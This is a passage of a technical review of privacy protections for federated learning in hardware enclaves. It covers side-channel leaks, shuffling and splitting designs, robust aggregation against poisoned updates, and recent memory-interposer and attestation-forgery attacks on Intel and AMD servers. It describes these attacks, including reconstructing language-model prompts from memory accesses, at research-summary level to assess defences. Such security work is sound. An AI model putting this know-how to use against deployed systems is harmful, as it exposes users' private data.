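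Many ordinary sorting programs would leak, because which entries they compare and move depends on the data. This algorithm uses a sorting network, which compares the same pairs of places in the same order every time. After each comparison it always writes both entries back, and it uses conditional moves to hide whether it swapped them. The third step also uses conditional moves, so the host can't see where one position ends and the next begins.

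If $n$ clients send $k$ changes each for a model with $d$ parameters, the simple method's running time grows with $nkd$. The sorting method's grows with

$$(nk + d)\,\log^2(nk + d)$$

For the 100 clients above, this comes to roughly 900 million instead of a trillion. The measured advantage was smaller, about a factor of ten, partly because the simple method goes through memory in order, which makes good use of the cache.

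### Faster and weaker versions

*OLIVE* reports that the sorting method was more than 10 times faster than one based on PathORAM, and that it aggregated updates for a million-parameter model in a few seconds. That test used 100 clients, each sending 1% of its parameters, on a workstation with 96 MB of enclave memory. The protection doesn't change the combined update, so the model loses no accuracy.

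The method was much slower with many clients. Sorting repeatedly compares entries that are far apart in the list, which works badly when the list doesn't fit in the cache. In one test with a federation of 10,000 clients, the list took up about 122 MB and didn't even fit in the enclave. Kato and colleagues therefore divided the clients into groups. The enclave sorts and adds up one group at a time and carries the total over to the next:

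| Task | Share of parameters sent | Time without groups | Best group size | Time with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 290 s | About 100 clients | About 10 s |
| CIFAR-100 images | 1% | 16 s | About 150 clients | 5.7 s |

Grouping doesn't weaken the protection, because the group totals never leave the enclave. Newer servers have far more enclave memory, but their processor caches are still limited, so grouping may remain useful.

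The researchers also considered a weaker guarantee called differential obliviousness. The program adds a random number of dummy accesses, so that the host sees a noisy count of how often the enclave used each position. This can be faster than full obliviousness for some database queries, but not for federated learning, because the program can only add accesses, not remove them, and the number of dummies grows with $kd$. In the example with a million parameters and 10,000 changes per client, $kd$ is 10 billion, while the 100 clients send only a million real changes, so full obliviousness takes less computation.

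### Leaks from protected virtual machines

*OLIVE* deals with SGX, but many newer systems, including Google's, run on protected virtual machines. Zhang and colleagues built a toolkit, SNPeek, to measure leaks from AMD's SEV-SNP. One program they tested was the TensorFlow Federated code that Google uses to find new words for Gboard. The code counts how often each item occurs, adds noise to the counts and publishes only the common items.

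In one test, the program received the web address "normal.com" nine times, followed by either the same address or "embarrassing.com". Because "embarrassing.com" was new, the program took longer to add it to its table and had one more count to process at the end. The host could see both differences in the page accesses. The differential privacy noise protected the published counts but didn't hide these differences.

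The attack is much stronger if the operator can fill the rest of the input with fake clients. In a simplified version of the program, when 99 fake reports of one address came before the target's report, the host could always tell which of two addresses the target had sent. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random number of dummy addresses, about 200 on average for a strong privacy setting. The dummies protected the stage that adds noise, but the stage that counts the reports still leaked information through the number of times the program used each page.

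Code that is safe on one kind of processor may leak on another. Zhang and colleagues also tested two protections for private database lookups on SEV-SNP: a scan of the whole database, and the ORAM that the messaging service Signal uses. They scored the attacker on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right). With page accesses alone, the attacker scored 0.03 against either protection. When the attacker could also see which blocks of ciphertext changed, the score rose to 0.80 for the scan and 0.32 for the ORAM. Signal's developers wrote the ORAM for SGX, which does not have this weakness in the same way, so the test does not show that Signal's own service leaks.

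A proof about memory accesses on SGX therefore does not automatically apply to federated learning on SEV-SNP. When a program writes a value back to memory, the list of accesses looks the same whether or not the value changed, but the ciphertext can reveal the difference.

Intel TDX hides the ciphertext and restricts the host's control over pages, but it still leaks memory access patterns. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recorded which pages and cache lines a TDX machine used. They needed control of the host's software, but no physical access and no cooperation from the protected machine. All three Xeon processor generations they tested were affected.

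Hornetz and colleagues mainly demonstrated their attack on language models. Before such a model processes a prompt, a program looks up each piece of text in a table, at a location that depends on the text. From these lookups, the host could reconstruct prompts with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The researchers also built an oblivious version of the table and found its overhead acceptable. They did not test federated learning, but aggregating sparse updates has the same weakness, because the memory locations the program accesses depend on private data.

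Intel and AMD leave the problem to software developers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement, says developers can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) classifies the techniques as known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model. It recommends that developers avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets and use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secrets. Independent reviews may also exclude these leaks. Google's security assessment of TDX 1.5, for example, did not cover attacks that reveal memory access patterns.

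Code inside an enclave can also be written to leak data deliberately. Some enclave services run code from outside companies in a sandbox that blocks the normal ways of sending data out. Zhang and colleagues showed that such code can still signal to the host through its memory use, at 497 kilobits per second or more. At that rate, leaking a 40 MB update would take about 11 minutes. An enclave that runs the operator's code therefore needs protection against that code as well as against the host.

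### Message lengths and memory use

Google has looked for similar leaks in its own confidential federated computations. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found that an insider could get around the differential privacy guarantee by observing the length of encrypted messages. Google's system spreads large jobs over several enclaves, which send each other intermediate results. Encryption hides the contents of these messages but not their length.

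Suppose an enclave counts which apps people use on which operating system, and fake clients have reported five Android apps, including Reddit. If the real client also reports Reddit on Android, the enclave increases an existing count, and its message is 190 bytes long. If the client reports Reddit on iOS, the enclave adds a new entry, and the message grows to 217 bytes. Anyone watching the network traffic can therefore tell which of the two the client reported.

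Google now adds a random amount of padding. For a message of length $v$, the padded length is

$$\tilde{v} = \max(v,\; v + \tau + \eta)$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a fixed amount that makes it very unlikely that the sum falls below $v$. Both depend on how much one person's data can change the length. If that were at most 27 bytes, the basic version of the method would add about 265 bytes on average for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$. The $\delta$ here belongs to differential privacy and allows for a small probability that the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails. The padding more than doubles a message of 190 bytes but hardly matters for a long one. In Google's tests, the relative overhead halved each time the number of groups doubled.

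The amount of memory in use can reveal the same kind of information. A table of counts usually grows in fixed steps, so an attacker could fill it with fake entries until one more would make it grow. The host can then check whether the real client's data made the table grow. Bell-Clark and colleagues propose randomising when the table grows. They had implemented the padding in Google's open-source library, but not yet this second defence.

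Neither leak affects a plain sum of full updates, because the table of totals and the combined update have fixed sizes. The leaks matter for word counts and other statistics in which the list of items depends on what clients send.

Bell-Clark and colleagues list four further leaks as open research problems: the timing of messages between enclaves, the pattern of data accesses, the pattern of code accesses, and changes in encrypted memory. Random delays can hide some timing differences, but they always slow the program down.

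NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed a Google service that runs AI models in enclaves and concluded that timing attacks could identify users. Google acknowledged a theoretical risk but replied that traffic from many simultaneous users makes it hard to link a query to a person. That protection would be weaker in a hospital federation with five clients, where the host may know which one has just sent an update.

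Google's newer method of adding up encrypted values is partly a response to these findings, because it leaves no individual values in the enclave's memory for a host to track. Gascón and Raykova cite SNPeek and TDXRay and expect researchers to find more side channels. In their protocol, the server can decrypt the total only with help from small committees of clients.

### Robust rules that depend on the data

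An enclave that only adds up full updates can make the same memory accesses every time. Robust aggregation rules, such as those in Akram and colleagues' smart contract, make this harder because they sort, compare and select.

Krum's distance calculations are safe for full updates if the program compares every pair of clients in a fixed order. But if it then copies the selected update directly from its place in memory, the host can see which client's update the new model contains, without the second run that a rollback attack needs.

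Computing the median or the trimmed mean with an ordinary sorting program could reveal how the clients' values rank. The running time of a filter like CrowdGuard's, which repeats its test until it finds nothing suspicious, could also reveal how many times the filter removed models.

Sorting networks and conditional moves could in principle hide these choices too, but *OLIVE* applies them only to sums and averages. Much of the recent work on private robust rules uses cryptography instead. *PRoVeFL* hides the values behind random masks that preserve their order, so a server can make the same selection it would make with the original values. It supports Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, among others. Whoever makes the selection still sees the order, which is similar to what a leaky sorting program would reveal.

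*Giskard* (2026) replaces sorting with counting. To find the median of one parameter, the system repeatedly asks how many clients have a value at or below some number. Take the five values from the earlier example: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50. The median is the third smallest, so the search looks for the point where the count reaches three:

| Number asked about | Clients at or below it | Where the median lies |
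|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | At or below 2 |
| 1 | 2 | Between 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | Between 1 and 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 4 | Between 1 and 1.25 |
| 1.125 | 3 | Between 1 and 1.125 |

Each client answers only 0 or 1 and must prove that its answer is one of the two. A malicious client can therefore change a count by at most one, whether its value is 1.2 or 50. Small committees of participants sum the hidden answers and add random noise before revealing a count, so nobody sees the individual values or their order. The result is only approximate, and every step of the search requires a new round of questions.

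## Does grouping, shuffling or splitting updates hide each client's contribution?

Oblivious algorithms hide what an enclave does with each client's update. Other designs change what the enclave or the server receives, so that no single piece shows one client's whole update. Clients can first combine their updates in small groups, a proxy can swap pieces between clients, or each client can divide its update among several enclaves.

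These designs rely on the fact that the average for a parameter depends only on the values the clients sent, not on who sent each value or in what order. The weighted changes of +0.02, −0.03 and +0.06 from the earlier example add up to 0.05 however the system rearranges them. The designs can therefore rearrange updates without adding noise, which would make the model worse. But rearranging can interfere with filtering out poisoned updates, because many filters have to examine one client's update as a whole.

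### ShuffleFL and random groups

*ShuffleFL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses groups of clients to protect the enclave that aggregates their updates from side channels. According to Li and colleagues, it assigns clients to groups at random and combines segments of their updates within each group.

Suppose clients A, B and C form a group, and their changes to one parameter are +0.20, −0.10 and +0.10. If the enclave receives only the group's total of +0.20, any information that leaks to the host about this total describes the group rather than client A.

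The public evidence on how well this works is thin. Neither Li and colleagues nor Rafi, Noor and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning*, report how much less the host learns or how much time the grouping takes. Li and colleagues also leave ShuffleFL out of the table in which they compare TrustFL, SEAR and other systems. Their accounts establish what the design is for, but not that it succeeds. (Zhu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *ShuffleFL*, describe an unrelated system with the same name, which deals with differences between users' devices.)

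Small groups are also vulnerable to collusion. If B and C learn the group's total, they can subtract their own changes to recover A's. *SMTFL* (2025) presents a grouping scheme that does not rely on trusted participants. The scheme changes the groups over time and divides one client's update to disguise those of the others in its group. It also includes checks meant to make collusion harder.

### Why a random group is not an oblivious algorithm

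With random grouping, the enclave's memory accesses still depend on private data, so they are not oblivious. Suppose client A sends changes for parameters 2 and 7, B for 2 and 5, and C for 3. When the enclave adds up the group's changes, it accesses totals 2, 3, 5 and 7. If A had changed parameter 1 instead of 2, the host would have seen an access to total 1 as well. Grouping only makes it harder for the host to tell which client's data caused an access. By the formal definition that *OLIVE* uses, $\delta$ is still 1, the worst possible value, for these two sets of changes.

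The host can also become more certain over time about whose data caused an access. If 100 clients are randomly split into groups of five each round, a host that knows who is in each group can look for the clients present every time an unusual parameter changes. If that parameter changes whenever client A takes part, there is an 85% chance after two such rounds that A is the only client who was in both groups.

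Shuffling can be oblivious too, but it takes a specially designed algorithm. *Prochlo* (2017), which presents a system for collecting usage statistics privately, describes one for SGX. The data is too large for the enclave's private memory, so most of it stays outside, encrypted. The enclave repeatedly brings in a batch, rearranges it in secret, re-encrypts it and writes it back. The host sees every transfer but should learn nothing about the final order.

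*Prochlo* measures the remaining risk as the total variation distance between the distribution of the shuffled orders and the uniform distribution, in which every order is equally likely. At a distance of 0.001, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.1 percentage points from its probability under a perfect shuffle. The published descriptions of ShuffleFL contain no comparable number.

Private memory is hard to achieve because the host can observe the enclave's cache use. In *Strongly Secure and Efficient Data Shuffle on Hardware Enclaves*, Chen, Tang and Zhou (2017) therefore set the stricter condition that cache misses during a shuffle on SGX must not depend on sensitive data. A cache miss occurs when the processor has to fetch data from main memory. Their program loads the data it needs in advance and uses a processor feature called TSX to detect any remaining misses.

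### MixNN: layers from different clients

MixNN moves the enclave away from the server. Boutet, Aalmoes and colleagues (2021), in *MIXNN*, argue that a server operator who wants to spy on clients will hardly adopt a secure aggregation protocol that prevents it. Their system is a proxy in an SGX enclave between the clients and the server. A volunteer or a non-profit organisation can run it, and the server doesn't have to change anything. It works like this:

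1. Each client encrypts its update for the proxy's enclave.
2. The enclave decrypts the update, splits it into the layers of the neural network, and stores each layer in a separate list.
3. Once the lists are full, the enclave picks one entry at random from each list and sends the server an update made up of these layers.
4. The next update to arrive fills the gaps, and the enclave puts together another one.

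With three clients and a network of three layers, the server might receive these updates:

| Received by the server | Layer 1 from | Layer 2 from | Layer 3 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | A | B | C |
| Update 2 | B | C | A |
| Update 3 | C | A | B |

Every layer from every client appears exactly once after mixing, so the average is the same as without the proxy. Boutet and colleagues' proof of this assumes that the proxy waits for all the clients in a round before mixing.

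To test the protection, they built an attack that infers a hidden attribute of a client, such as gender, by comparing its update with those of models trained only on men's or only on women's data. The server could also send clients a specially chosen model that made the difference easier to see. Two of the datasets contain movement recordings from phones, MotionSense and MobiAct, and one contains photographs of faces. For CIFAR-10, the researchers divided 20 clients into three groups that each had mostly images of certain classes, and the attack had to identify the group:

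| Dataset and hidden attribute | Attack accuracy without protection | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, preferred classes | 100% after four rounds | 33% |
| MotionSense, gender | About 80% after five rounds | About 50% |
| MobiAct, gender | About 94% after five rounds | About 50% |
| Faces, gender | About 66% after five rounds | About 50% |

With MixNN, the attack did little better than guessing on all four datasets, and the model's accuracy stayed the same. Adding random noise to the updates lowered accuracy by about 10% and still revealed much more than MixNN did.

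The proxy took 0.19 seconds to process an update for the CIFAR-10 model, nearly all of it for decryption, and 0.03 seconds to mix the layers. Each update took up 26.9 MB in the enclave, though, or 51.3 MB for a slightly larger model. Only three of the smaller updates fit in the 96 MB available, while 20 would need 538 MB. Boutet and colleagues suggest encrypting the rest, storing them outside the enclave and hiding the accesses with ORAM. They call the overhead negligible because clients send updates only occasionally, but their timings do not include it.

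A server could try to work out which layers came from the same client. Boutet and colleagues consider this difficult because every client in their tests had at least a few others with very similar updates. Such similarity is less likely in a small federation with strongly non-IID data, where a children's hospital's updates may resemble no other client's.

### Putting shuffled pieces back together

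Shuffling can also hide who sent an update without splitting it. In the shuffle model, a shuffler removes the senders' names and passes on complete updates in random order. Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026) found in *IntraShuffler* that this gives little protection when clients' data is non-IID, because each client's updates keep a characteristic direction from round to round.

In some federations, each client adds noise to its update and chooses its own level of privacy, ε. The server gives noisier updates less weight, so the shuffler has to pass on the ε of each update. A curious server then knows how much noise an update contains. It can use a trained model to remove some of the noise, infer something about the client's data from the result, and match the update with similar ones from other rounds.

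The tests had 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. Without shuffling, removing noise raised the share of updates the server linked correctly from 18% to 76%. With household electricity data, the server could also tell homes that used power mainly by day from those that used it mainly at night. Shuffling whole updates reduced the accuracy of such inferences only from 78% to 69%.

IntraShuffler, the defence that Riya and colleagues propose, shuffles individual parameters between clients. Each update that reaches the server may take its first parameter from client A, its second from C and its third from B. Mixing whole layers, they argue, is too coarse because it preserves the relationships between parameters within a layer. The shuffler first sorts clients with similar values of ε into buckets, merging any that are too small, and shuffles only within a bucket, so that the server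 can still weight the updates sensibly. The table shows how often the server's inference succeeded:

| Client's privacy setting | No shuffling | Whole updates shuffled | IntraShuffler |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε up to 1 (most noise) | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| ε above 1 and up to 4 | 63% | 55% | 34% |
| ε above 4 (least noise) | 81% | 72% | 36% |

The buckets also kept the model accurate. In forecasts of electricity use in commercial buildings, the error was 0.393 with buckets, 0.392 when the shuffler shuffled whole updates, and 0.518 when it mixed the parameters of all clients together.

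Even shuffling single parameters may not hide a client's contribution. *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2026) studies attacks in which a curious server tries to find out which client owns a particular training example. According to Riya and colleagues, the paper shows that a server can sometimes recombine the shuffled parameters of a model's last layer and identify the source. This works only if the server already knows the distribution of the target client's data and the clients haven't added noise to their updates. The first condition may be easier to meet among a few hospitals with well-known specialities than among millions of phones.

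Riya and colleagues consider recombination infeasible in their setting. If a bucket holds $n$ clients and each update has $d$ parameters, there are $n^d$ ways to assemble one complete update, or about $10^{6021}$ for four clients and 10,000 parameters. This count may overstate the difficulty of an attack, since an attacker may not need the complete update. The attack on the last layer worked with only a small part of the model.

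Smaller buckets also give less protection. In the worst case, every client chooses a different ε and is alone in its bucket, so shuffling has no effect. Merging buckets avoids this but mixes updates with very different amounts of noise. IntraShuffler assumes that the shuffler does not collude with the server. An attested enclave like MixNN's could serve as this shuffler, but Riya and colleagues leave combining IntraShuffler with TEEs to future work.

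### TRUDA and DeTA: a fragment for each enclave

A MixNN proxy holds every client's complete update before mixing, so anyone who breaks into its enclave gets them all. The same is true of a single aggregation enclave. Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues (2021), in *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning*, avoid this with TRUDA, which divides each update among several enclaves before it leaves the client. The same researchers developed the design further in Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues (2024), *DeTA*. It is meant for federations of organisations and works as follows:

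1. Before training, the clients agree on a random map that assigns every parameter of the model to one of the enclaves.
2. A service that the clients control attests each enclave and gives it a signing key. Each client then sends every enclave a nonce and checks the signature on the reply.
3. In each round, the client trains, splits its update according to the map and changes the order of the parameters within each part. The order depends on a secret key that the clients share and on a fresh identifier for the round, so all clients use the same one.
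4. Each enclave aggregates the parts it receives and sends back the result.
5. The clients restore the original order and put the new model together.

Suppose a model has six parameters, and the map assigns 1, 4 and 5 to enclave X and the rest to enclave Y. Clients A and B have these changes:

| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
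| Client B | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

If this round's parameter order for enclave X is 5, 1, 4, client A sends it −0.3, +0.2 and 0.0, and client B sends +0.1, +0.4 and −0.2. The enclave returns the averages −0.1, +0.3 and −0.1. Only the clients know that the first average belongs to parameter 5. An attacker who breaks into enclave X gets half of each update, in an unknown order and without the model's structure. Breaking into both enclaves gives the attacker all the numbers, but the attacker still has to find the order.

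Cheng and colleagues argue that finding the order requires trying every possible key, which is infeasible if the key is long enough. But every client has the key, so one dishonest client could give it to an attacker who has broken into the enclaves. DeTA excludes this possibility by assuming that clients can be trusted.

Reordering also preserves the distances between clients' updates, because all clients use the same order. An attacker inside an enclave could therefore still see which hospitals' updates resemble one another, although not what the individual parameters mean.

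### How DeTA performed

Cheng and colleagues tested the worst case, in which an attacker has broken into the enclaves and tries to reconstruct clients' training images. They used three published attacks, which search for an image that would have produced the observed update. Two of them, DLG and iDLG, targeted 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and a small, untrained network. The table shows the share of images that the attacks reconstructed recognisably:

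| What the attacker obtained | DLG | iDLG |
|---|---|---|
| The whole update in its original order | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| 60% of the parameters in their original order | 0% | 0% |
| 20% of the parameters in their original order | 0% | 0% |
| The whole update, reordered | 0% | 0% |

The third attack, on 50 larger images from ImageNet, also produced nothing recognisable once the updates were split or reordered. The tests favoured the attacker in one respect, because the attacker could query the complete model, which DeTA's enclaves never hold. However, the researchers used public versions of the attacks, which expect a complete update in the right order. The results therefore show that DeTA stops existing tools, but are weaker evidence about attacks designed for fragments. They also do not cover attempts to infer a gender or a diagnosis, which may take less information than reconstructing a recognisable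 picture.

For the speed tests, the team ran three enclaves on AMD servers and compared them with ordinary federated learning on a single server:

| Task | Clients | Single server | DeTA | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 10 rounds | 4 | 54.3 s | 75.8 s | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 images, 30 rounds | 4 | 157.4 s | 182.9 s | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 images, 30 rounds | 8 | 477.3 s | 498.7 s | 4% |
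| Scanned documents, VGG16, 30 rounds | 8 | 2.46 h | 2.85 h | 16% |

Three rounds of the digit task took more than 2,000 seconds with homomorphic encryption. In this setting, DeTA was about 4% faster than the single server because its enclaves worked on their smaller parts in parallel.

Splitting updates doesn't change their average, so accuracy should stay the same. In the tests, accuracy with DeTA was up to five percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points lower on the scanned documents, probably because of chance differences between training runs.

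DeTA's threat model includes operators who tamper with aggregation, but its prototype ran on first-generation AMD SEV processors, which lack the memory integrity protection of SEV-SNP. Splitting updates also leaves DeTA open to the rollbacks and withheld messages described earlier.

### What the filter no longer sees

MixNN, IntraShuffler and DeTA leave poisoning out of their threat models. Whether a server could add a robust aggregation rule depends on what the rule compares.

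The median and the trimmed mean give the same result after mixing or reordering, because they treat each parameter separately. Krum compares whole updates, so mixing can weaken it by spreading poisoned layers across more of them. Suppose 20 clients train a network with five layers and two of them are malicious. Krum needs only seven clients to tolerate two bad updates. But if MixNN sends each client's five layers to five different updates, up to ten of the 20 mixed updates contain a poisoned layer, and Krum would need 23 clients to tolerate that many. The server also can't exclude the malicious clients, since it doesn't know whose layers it has received.

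In DeTA, each enclave can run Krum or a similar filter on its own part of the updates. Cheng and colleagues expect this to still remove outliers because reordering parameters preserves the distances between updates, but they did not test it under attack. One enclave could also accept a client that another rejects, so the new model would contain only some of that client's parameters. FLTrust doesn't fit the design because it must compare each update with a reference model on the server. For such rules, Cheng and colleagues suggest going back to a single enclave that receives whole updates.

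Group averages cause the most trouble. Suppose client A sends 11.00 and is in a group with four honest clients that each send 1.05. A filter can easily recognise the group's average of 3.04 as unusual, but it can only discard the whole group, including the four honest clients.

A more careful attacker may go unnoticed. Say that honest values typically differ from their mean by 0.2, and a malicious client sends a value that is 1.0 too high. On its own, this value is five times the typical difference from the mean. In a group of $g$ clients, the attacker shifts the average by only $1.0/g$, while the typical difference between honest groups shrinks to $0.2/\sqrt{g}$. The ratio of the two is

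$$\frac{1.0/g}{0.2/\sqrt{g}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{g}}$$

For a group of five it is 2.2, and for a group of ten 1.6, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain a malicious client. If a share $p$ of clients is malicious and the system assigns clients independently, a group of $g$ is free of them with probability $(1-p)^g$. The median and similar rules need most groups to be clean, which limits the group size:

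| Malicious clients | Groups of 5 that are clean | Groups of 10 that are clean | Largest group size at which most groups are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 13 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 6 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3 |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 1 |

These are averages, so a single round can turn out worse. Even a perfect filter would exclude many honest clients, because it would remove every group containing a malicious client. If 10% of clients are malicious, it would exclude about a third of the honest clients with groups of five and 61% with groups of ten.

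SHARE, a framework that Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo proposed in 2021, places clients in random clusters, uses cryptographic secure averaging within each cluster, and applies a robust aggregation rule to the cluster averages. The server therefore never sees an individual update but can still reject a suspicious cluster. SHARE uses random groups to make filtering compatible with secure aggregation, whereas ShuffleFL uses them mainly to defend against side-channel attacks.

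Averaging before filtering, as in the bucketing method described earlier, can help honest clients when data is non-IID. If an honest children's hospital sends 3.00 and is grouped with four clients that send 1.05, the average is 1.44, which the filter is less likely to discard than 3.00. Averaging also makes an attacker's outlying update less likely to be discarded, and the filter can't distinguish it from the hospital's.

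Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural Network Shuffling for Secure and Private Federated Learning* that existing defences often address privacy leaks and poisoning separately, which reduces robustness or accuracy. They designed their framework, Tazza, to address both, and *RAIN* (2026) pursues robust aggregation within the shuffle model. An enclave that filters complete updates before combining them, as in SEAR, avoids the conflict between privacy and defence against poisoning, but it gives up the protection that splitting provides.

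Group size is easier to choose in a large federation. Splitting 1,000 phones into groups of five still gives the filter 200 averages to compare, but splitting ten hospitals the same way gives it only two. If those two disagree, no rule can identify the attacker's group from the averages alone.

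## What still holds when the enclave hardware is broken?

Most of the defences described so far assume that the host cannot read an enclave's memory or forge its attestation reports. Since December 2024, researchers have broken both assumptions on Intel and AMD servers, sometimes with parts that cost less than $200. The protections a federation keeps after such an attack depend on what the attacker obtained and how much the design relied on the enclave.

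### Attacks since late 2024

Several of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that someone inserts between the processor and a memory module. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer types of server memory:

| Attack | Access needed | What it exposed | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | Physical access, or on some machines only control of the host | SEV-SNP: replay of old memory contents and forged attestation. SGX: only the pattern of writes | Yes, with firmware |
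| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Limited physical access and control of the host | Protected memory on SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | No |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Physical access, or tampering before delivery | An SGX attestation key, on DDR4 | No |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | SGX and TDX attestation keys, and signing keys inside a SEV-SNP machine, on DDR5 | No |
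| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief visit and control of the host | TDX: protected memory and forged attestation. Also affects newer SGX servers and SEV-SNP | A stricter TDX mode prevents the memory reads shown, but not the forgery |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | SEV-SNP: reading and changing memory, forged attestation | Firmware dated August 2026, with more planned for December |
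| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | SEV-SNP: processor register contents, including a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for November |

The BadRAM attack uses memory modules that give the processor false information at start-up, as the University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* explains. The equipment cost about $10, according to SecurityWeek. On Intel's chips, the attack revealed when a program wrote to memory but not what it wrote, as heise's *BadRAM* reports. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware updates for two generations of EPYC server processors. An updated machine's attestation report shows that it has checked for the problem, so clients can refuse machines that haven't.

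The interposer attacks are harder to fix. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) traces them to a change in how server processors encrypt memory. Earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger encryption but protected only up to 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB, the server versions use weaker encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The larger enclaves let an aggregation server hold hundreds of updates at once, but someone who can reach the memory chips can attack them more easily. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption on existing processors.

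The newer designs also lack a cryptographic check that memory contents are current. SEV-SNP's table of page owners is meant to stop a hypervisor from restoring old contents, but a device on the memory connection can get around it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built such a device from $159 worth of parts. Theirs is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). TEE.fail only monitored memory traffic, whereas DDRop also interferes with it.

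The Mior and Skyfall attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack, and The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that it worked in all 1,000 attempts. It worked even when the processor hid encrypted memory from the hypervisor, a feature AMD added to prevent the ciphertext leaks described earlier. The researchers tested one AMD Zen 5 processor and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too.

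*SKYFALL* builds on an earlier group of AMD processor flaws. To recover the disk-encryption key, the researchers changed the test machine so that it paused while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use an existing tool to reach the same point, but the test doesn't show how easy that would be.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents another software-only attack, on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. It extracts the secret seed behind the chip's attestation key.

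Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX after its Xeon Diamond Rapids processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Systems built for SGX, such as SEAR and DIST-FL, will eventually have to move off it, but TDX is also vulnerable to TEE.fail and DDRop.

### Stolen updates and forged reports

If an attacker can read the aggregation enclave's memory during round 12, the updates of that round are no longer private. An enclave that keeps only a running sum holds one update at a time, but an attacker who watches the whole round sees every update. A robust aggregation rule that compares many updates may let the attacker read them all at once. The average is still correct, so clients A, B and C receive 1.05 and have no reason to suspect a leak.

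The host may also have saved encrypted messages from earlier rounds. If the enclave sets up new keys with the clients in every round and erases the old ones, a leak in round 12 doesn't help the host read messages from round 7. The host can decrypt everything it has saved if the enclave reuses the same keys. A service that holds keys for many uploads, such as the one in Google's system, is therefore a more valuable target than an enclave that processes a single batch.

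A stolen attestation key does more damage. Anyone who has it can sign a report containing the approved measurement, the client's nonce and their own public key, without running the approved program. Client A finds a valid signature, the right measurement and its own nonce, so it encrypts its update with the attacker's key. The fake enclave can also skip the robust aggregation rule, leave out client C or return any model the attacker chooses.

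With a key from one Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestation reports on any computer, so an attacker doesn't need the key from the server that aggregates the updates. If clients accept every genuine Intel processor, their privacy depends on the least protected one. Requiring up-to-date machines would not have prevented this. The TEE.fail keys came from machines that Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted, and so did the key in WireTap, according to The Hacker News (2025).

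The problem also affects GPUs. Chuang and colleagues passed off an NVIDIA attestation report from another computer as their own while running the work without protection. A federation that trains on protected GPUs therefore also needs proof that the GPU belongs to the attested machine.

An attacker who can read enclave memory can potentially forge attestations because, as Guo and colleagues note, SGX keeps its attestation key in the memory of a special enclave. An exclave's key stays in a separate security processor, but that processor can have flaws too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that could let an attacker run their own code on it.

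A dishonest client can also use a stolen key. It could send 11.00 with a forged report that the approved training program produced this value. If the server also applies a robust aggregation rule, that rule still limits the effect of the false value, so forged reports are most dangerous where the server relies on attestation instead of checking the updates themselves.

An attacker may be able to divert a client's connection even without a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with ordinary connection encryption. A client could verify a genuine server but end up encrypting its data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.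 The flaw affects products including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel states that the new research does not change its position that physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation for the same reason, as it had said of Battering RAM a month earlier.

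The companies do fix some vulnerabilities to physical attacks. AMD released updates for BadRAM and for the flaw in its security processor, even though it considers the second outside its threat model. Other vulnerabilities may remain partly because firmware can add a missing check but cannot replace the memory encryption built into a chip.

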